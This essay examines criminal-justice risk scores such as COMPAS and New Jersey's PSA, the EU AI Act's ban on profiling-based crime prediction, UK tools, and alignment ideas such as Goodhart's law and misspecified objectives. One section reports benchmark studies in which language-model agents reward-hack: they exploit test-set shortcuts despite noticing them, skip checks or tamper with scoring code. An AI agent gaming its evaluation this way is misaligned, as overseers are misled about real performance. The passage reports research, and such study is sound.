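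Another objection would apply even to a tool with none of these flaws. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), Narayanan imagines that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. Courts would still have been jailing people to prevent crimes they had not committed. Critics of this practice, which some call "precrime", argue that people should be held responsible for what they have done, and that the state fails to respect them as responsible agents if it jails them for what it expects them to do. Narayanan thinks the debate is important but does not take a side in the paper.

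The objection is strong against detention but weak against a text message or a job offer, which leave people free to act as they choose. It applies to judges as much as to software, because a judge who detains a man for seeming dangerous is acting on a crime that hasn't happened, whether or not she has seen a risk score.

### If nobody used a score

New Jersey's law requires courts to consider the danger a defendant poses, so without the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), judges there would have to predict it unaided. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgement as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary. A state that wanted to stop predicting would have to change what it asks judges to decide, for example by releasing everyone accused of certain offences.

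Fixed rules also have problems. Wang and colleagues discuss research on government programmes in which officials never stated their goals precisely or tested whether the rules achieved them. Interest groups also got their favoured categories added to the rules in these programmes. A rule can also rest on an unstated prediction. New Jersey's automatic recommendation against release for certain weapons charges makes sense only if people facing those charges are dangerous, and officials could test that assumption with data. But a defendant can read a rule and see why it applies to him.

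Refusing to predict can also leave potential victims exposed. Prediction could have brought the 83 people who were shot to the attention of programmes that might have helped them, whereas outreach workers can't refer men they have never met. Heller and colleagues argue that ignoring such information is also harmful. But this can justify using a score only if someone knows how to prevent the violence, as READI may. For pretrial detention, the best evaluations found little sign that giving judges scores reduces crime, so refusing to use them may do potential victims very little harm.

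The weakness of human judgement is a good reason to test a tool wherever the law already requires an official to predict wrongdoing, but it does little to justify starting to score people whom nobody had to judge, such as the teenagers on Pasco County's list.

### What the European Union bans

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely" on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their behaviour or economic situation. The ban covers both selling and using a system for this purpose. The Act's preamble links the ban to the presumption of innocence and says that people should be judged on their actual behaviour.

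The Act still allows AI that helps a person assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, police who have fingerprints and a witness can use AI to help them assess whether a suspect was involved.

The European Commission explained the ban in non-binding guidelines in February 2025. One of its examples of a banned system predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The ban generally does not cover forecasts of where crime will happen. To stop deployers from escaping the ban by adding a token fact to a profile, the Commission says that any additional element must be real, substantial and meaningful.

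Because of the word "solely", the ban doesn't cover police AI systems that predict offending partly on some other basis. The Act classes these as high-risk, along with police tools that predict who will become a victim. Jorgensen and colleagues say the duties for high-risk systems include impact assessments, transparency and human oversight. They also report criticism that the exemptions for police allow much of what the Act appears to limit.

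The line is hard to draw, and a regulator could reasonably put the PSA on either side of it. The PSA counts the current charge, which is a fact about a suspected crime, but most of its points come from the defendant's age and record, and it predicts future conduct instead of helping to establish what the defendant did. It might also not count as AI under the Act, because it is a short sum with fixed points.

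The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and remains in force in late 2026. The Act as passed in 2024 set a later date, August 2026, for most of the duties for high-risk systems, and gave public authorities until 2030 to bring older systems into line. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the August 2026 date to December 2027 at the latest for tools of this kind.

### What Britain is still building

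The UK has no equivalent ban, and its government is still developing tools that score individuals. In July 2025 the Ministry of Justice announced plans for an AI "violence predictor" in prisons, which would use factors such as a prisoner's age and involvement in past violence. Earlier that year the campaign group Statewatch had published documents about a ministry study, originally called the Homicide Prediction Project, of whether official data could help identify people likely to kill. The ministry said the study was only for research.

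British probation officers already use OASys to assess the risk of reoffending. Jorgensen and colleagues point out that it includes questions about housing and benefits, and that officers use the answers to plan supervision. It therefore partly addresses the question that the workshop participants preferred, although an officer who knows that a man has nowhere to live does not necessarily know how much a flat would reduce his risk.

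The UK relies mostly on voluntary guidance to control police use of AI. Since December 2024, central government departments have had to publish information about the algorithmic tools they use, but police forces don't have to. Jorgensen and colleagues found that only two police records had been published as of 2025. Someone scored by a British police force may have no way to learn that the tool exists or what it predicts.

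## What do these cases show about specifying objectives for AI systems?

COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) predict arrests because courts can count arrests but not crimes. Developers of other AI systems also usually train them on a proxy, a score that only roughly measures what the developers want. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people want, have theories of when a proxy will fail. Courts and police forces have used risk tools for long enough that researchers can test some of these theories.

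### Four ways a proxy can fail

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen. In the paper, a regulator has a goal it can't observe, so it acts on a metric instead. A court, for example, can't observe how dangerous a defendant is, so it might act on his risk score.

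The simplest form, regressional Goodhart, requires only that the score equal true danger plus random error (M = G + noise). People with very high scores tend to be more dangerous than average, but they also tend to have errors that pushed their scores up. If danger and error both follow bell curves with the same spread, defendants who score 30 points above the mean are, on average, only 15 points above the mean in danger.

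Cook County's violence flag may be an example. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* quotes Sharlyn Grace, who ran a Chicago bail fund, as saying that 1 percent of flagged defendants were rearrested, compared with half of 1 percent of the others. Flagged defendants were twice as likely to be rearrested, but a judge who took the flag to mean "violent" would have been wrong about nearly all of them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct the error. Cook County could have shown judges "1 percent" instead of a flag. But the correction works only if someone knows how large the error is, and nobody knows how large the gap is between arrests and offending.

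In extremal Goodhart, selecting for very high values of a metric leads to conditions where the metric no longer tracks the goal as it used to. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. None of the risk-scoring cases fits well. The PSA overstates risk in counties with little violence because those counties differ from its training data, not because anyone pushed scores higher. A court also chooses among the people police bring in, so it can't produce defendants more extreme than the ones who already exist. READI comes closest, because the algorithm's higher-risk picks showed no clear benefit, but the higher-risk men among the outreach referrals did seem to benefit.

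Causal Goodhart fits these cases much better. The regulator's own action changes the link between the metric and the goal, as when a teacher alters pupils' marks without teaching them anything. Pasco County's crime figures could improve if deputies forced families to move out of the county. Similarly, a short jail sentence raises the New Jersey suspect's next PSA total whether or not it makes him more dangerous.

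An intervention can also improve a proxy. Suppose 38 of every 100 people miss court, and 3 of them are fleeing. If text message reminders get 8 people to court who would have forgotten, 3 of the remaining 30 are fleeing, so a missed court date becomes slightly better evidence of flight.

Adversarial Goodhart involves someone with different goals who responds to the metric. One version is the "cobra effect", named after a story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them for the reward. The kidney score that might have led patients to neglect their kidneys was only a proposal. Defendants have few ways to game the PSA, because they can't change their age or their record, but officials have more room to game the system. New Jersey automatically recommends against release for certain firearms charges, which gives a prosecutor who wants a defendant in jail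 a reason to add one, though this isn't evidence that prosecutors do so.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, under which pushing a metric further doesn't help the goal, from a strong version, under which it harms the goal. They prove that which version applies depends on how often the metric and the goal are very far apart. If such large errors are common enough, the highest scores may come mostly from them. Determining which version applies to a bail tool would require a measure of true offending to compare with its scores.

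### When the objective leaves something out

A proxy can also measure one valuable thing perfectly and omit another. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but who gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so once the machine reaches the limit, it can increase one only by reducing another. It then keeps raising its objective as far as it can by reducing the attributes the objective omits.

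In one illustration, a company that ranks posts on a website cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, but its objective includes only the first two. As the system optimizes this objective, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the objective includes.

For a court, let s be safety from recorded crime and l be defendants' liberty. Suppose the public values them equally, so that true utility is s + l. Neither can fall below zero, and the shared limit is

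s² + l² ≤ 100

The court's objective is s alone.

| | Safety (the proxy) | Liberty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| | 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| Best point | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| | 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| | 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| End | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

The first step reduces liberty by 1.6 units and increases safety by 3.2 units, while the last reduces liberty by 2.8 units and increases safety by 0.4. An official who tracked only recorded crime would see improvement at every step, including those that left the public worse off.

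Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Their main theorem is stronger. Under two conditions, optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes true utility below any given level. The first condition is, roughly, that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. This tends to hold when each extra unit of an attribute adds less value, relative to the resources it uses, than the one before. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough.

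The second condition matters a great deal. In the table, liberty stops at zero, so utility never falls below 10. If the public valued safety twice as much as liberty, utility would start at 15.2 and end at 20. Ignoring liberty would then leave people better off than at the start, though short of the maximum of 22.4.

### Does a bail tool meet the conditions?

The PSA predicts arrests and missed court dates but not how jail would affect the defendant, which people also care about. It may even leave out the main reason a county adopted it. Koepke and Robinson's *Danger Ahead* describes bail reforms as efforts to shrink jails by holding fewer poor, low-risk defendants. But the judge who makes the decision is still supposed to weigh the defendant's liberty, so the decision can still consider what the score leaves out.

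The shared limit is more doubtful. In the New York simulation, the city could have jailed far fewer people without more missed court dates, which suggests that it was far from the limit. Text reminders reduced both missed court dates and arrest warrants. Outcomes can also be worse than in the model, since jailing borderline defendants may take away their liberty without adding any safety.

The assumption of relentless optimisation is the least realistic. The PSA's formula is fixed and does not push a court to detain more and more people. Kentucky's judges returned to their earlier habits. A legislature might keep lowering the threshold after every notorious crime, but that pressure would come from voters and politicians.

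The theorem also leaves out label bias, because it assumes that people value the attributes in the objective. Recorded crime isn't quite such an attribute, since police can lower it just by recording less. A court could therefore add liberty to its objective and still treat Ben as twice as dangerous as Alan.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies, and courts can use versions of both. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant while improving the others. Kleinberg and colleagues did something like this in one of their simulations by keeping the number of people in jail fixed. However, a jail population of the same size can include more parents or more people with jobs, and a court can't hold these attributes constant if it doesn't record them.

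The other remedy is to revise the objective as conditions change, concentrating each time on what matters most. This is guaranteed to help only if the optimiser wastes nothing and people revise the objective before the optimiser has changed the world too much. Allegheny County dropped its repeat-report model fairly quickly, about two years after launch. A small county that needs years to collect data on enough arrests for violent crime can't correct its tool nearly as fast.

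### Whose goals should the system serve?

Both remedies assume that only one person's goals count. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two problems that researchers often treat as one. Direct alignment means that a system pursues its operator's goals, regardless of how this affects other people, while social alignment means that it pursues society's goals, taking into account everyone it affects.

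They give the example of Mark, whose software maximises engagement on a social network and also increases political polarisation. If the polarisation dismays Mark, he has a direct alignment problem, because the system has damaged something he cares about. Of the three kinds of failure distinguished earlier, this is a misspecified goal. If he knows about the polarisation and carries on, the same software is doing what he wants, and the problem is a social one, a conflict of interest between him and everyone else.

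Economists call uncompensated effects on others externalities, and jail before trial has large ones. Suppose a month in jail costs the county 1 unit, does 20 units of harm to the defendant, and would certainly prevent a crime the defendant might otherwise commit, which would do 80 units of harm. A perfectly calibrated tool, trained on a perfect record of offending, puts the defendant's risk of committing that crime at 10 percent.

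| | County's calculation | Everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented | 8 | 8 |
| Cost of jail | 1 | 21 |
| Net result | Gain of 7 | Loss of 13 |

The county is right by its own standard to jail the defendant, because his predicted risk is above its threshold of 1.25 percent. A threshold that counted everyone's losses would be about 26 percent. The tool therefore meets the county's objective, but it leads the county to jail defendants whose risk falls between the two thresholds, even though jailing them causes more loss overall than it prevents.

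Better prediction would help in some of these cases. If the county knew for certain who would commit the crime, it would jail only those people, and preventing 80 units of harm would justify the 21 units of loss that jail causes. But even with perfect prediction, the county would gain by jailing someone to prevent a crime that does only 10 units of harm, although the total loss would be greater than the benefit.

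Social alignment is also harder to define than direct alignment, because there may be no single set of goals to align with. Korinek and Balwit cite Kenneth Arrow's proof that no general method can combine individual preferences into a complete and rational social ranking without making one person a dictator. They therefore set a lower standard, under which a system is socially aligned if it doesn't contradict the preferences on which people generally agree. Most people would agree that a court shouldn't jail someone who is no danger to anyone, but they may disagree about jailing a man with a 30 percent risk of violence. A legislature or court has to decide that question, because the standard doesn't settle it.

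Rights are one way to settle part of the ranking and leave the rest open. The European Union's ban on predicting crime solely from profiling, for example, rules out one practice without setting a threshold for any other.

The answer also depends on how large a group you consider. Driving families out of Pasco County may please many people there but be bad for Florida as a whole.

### Objectives as incomplete contracts

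Even a deployer who wants to count everyone's losses can't write them all down. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's objective with a contract between an employer and a worker. Economists have long held that complete contracts are usually impossible. The parties don't foresee every situation, some terms cost too much to write, and courts can't verify some facts. Sometimes the parties also leave gaps on purpose, to renegotiate later or let a judge decide.

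Most of this has a parallel in pretrial risk scoring. The PSA counts missed court dates regardless of the reason, because courts seldom record why people were absent. New Jersey's legislature let the director of the courts choose the tool, and it later barred certain marijuana charges from counting, which is a kind of renegotiation.

A contract works despite its gaps because the people who carry it out fill them in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe someone paid for each box she moves across a room. Her contract never mentions vases, but if one appears in her path, she walks around it because she knows that breaking things has consequences. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over.

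In court, the judge has the worker's role. Virginia's judges filled a gap when they were lenient towards young defendants with high scores. A judge can also hear that a homeless defendant has help getting to court. Shameka Parrish-Wright of the Bail Project, a charity that pays bail, told The Intercept (2020) that her homeless clients in Kentucky return to court with the group's help. The state's tool nevertheless counted the lack of a permanent address as a sign of high risk.

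But judges can fill gaps badly. Megan Stevenson told The Intercept that Kentucky's judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. The label was the same for both groups, so any unequal treatment came from the judges. Leaving gaps to human discretion therefore helps only to the extent that officials apply good norms.

The contract literature also describes the risk of rewarding what is easy to measure. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, a county that evaluated its judges by rearrest rates would encourage them to jail more people. Adding days in jail to the measure would help, but lost jobs and broken families are much harder to count. In such cases, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield sometimes recommend a weaker reward for the measurable task, even though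 a stronger one is available.

### A risk score does not look for loopholes

The comparison with AI alignment has an important limit. The PSA adds up points. It has no goal, and it can't try a different method when one fails or alter the records that officials use to evaluate it. Training a machine-learning model involves optimisation, but the developer chooses the data and the error measure, and the finished model only produces scores. Developers, judges and police commanders decide what to do next.

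*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents built from large language models on tasks that involved building prediction models from tables of invented data. Each agent repeatedly edited a program and checked its score on a public test set. Every task contained a deliberate shortcut. In one, the same "entities", which might stand for people or devices, appeared in both the training data and the public test set, so an agent could look up an entity's past results instead of finding a general pattern. This raised the public score but was useless on a hidden test set with new entities.

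Two language model judges classified 57.1 percent of the runs as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The rate was 54 percent when the instructions warned against such shortcuts and 60.2 percent when they did not. In most cases where both judges agreed, the agent had recognised the shortcut or questioned its method but submitted the result anyway.

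The figure should be interpreted carefully, because the judges also counted solutions that agents reached through ordinary optimisation. An agent told only to get the lowest error might reasonably use an entity's past results, and the instructions would then be partly at fault. The 54 percent is better evidence of misbehaviour, because those agents had a rule against it.

Loophole-seeking is common in some settings but not inevitable, and its rate varies a great deal between models and tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found rates from 0 to 13.9 percent on tasks where agents could, for example, skip a check or tamper with the code that scored them. Simple changes that made the tests harder to exploit cut the rate by 87.7 percent.

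An ordinary risk model would also use the entity labels if its developer left them in the data. But an agent can inspect the test, find a shortcut and write the code to exploit it. Courts have learned nothing from COMPAS about how often an agent will do that, or whether a warning will stop it.

Unlike courts, Prasad and colleagues had designed the data, so they could compare each public score with a hidden test and see which gains were real. A court has no hidden record of who actually offended, so a bad proxy can stay in use for years even if no agent exploits it.

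### Alignment, or measurement and politics?

Some researchers treat cases like these as central to AI. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) uses real-world examples of Goodhart's law to examine the harm from overemphasising metrics. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield classify fairness and bias in algorithms as alignment problems and regard misspecified rewards as routine and largely unavoidable. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that Goodhart effects matter more as optimisation gets stronger. Officials could make worse mistakes with a powerful system that few people understand than they make with a nine-factor sum that critics can examine line by line.

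The opposing view is that these are familiar problems of bad data and unequal power, and that calling them alignment problems makes them sound like something engineers can fix. Laufer and colleagues support part of this view, pointing out that an optimisation problem takes for granted who makes the decision and which options are available. A model that helps a judge choose between jail and release does not address whether the county should have paid for a bus. New Jersey's attorney general and the PSA's backers disagree about when a charge should count against release, and no technique for stating objectives will determine who is right.

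If stronger optimisation makes a bad proxy worse, a model that gets better at predicting its target should sometimes get worse at serving the intended goal. The clearest example comes from health care, where extra facts about patients made a model that predicted costs worse at finding the sickest. For crime, the same effect has appeared only in simulations with assumed rates of offending. In the New York simulation, by contrast, better predictions of missed court dates also reduced simulated arrests for violence. Risk tools therefore provide little direct evidence that greater capability makes misspecification more harmful.

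These cases provide much better evidence that institutions choose convenient proxies, omit losses that fall on other people and struggle to notice either mistake. Those are alignment problems in Korinek and Balwit's broad sense, and also problems of measurement and politics, so the two views conflict less than they seem to and differ mainly over who should fix the problems. Allegheny County's developers could replace a bad prediction target because the county wanted a better one. In Pasco, deputies wanted some families to leave, and a developer could have made their list more accurate but could not have changed that goal.
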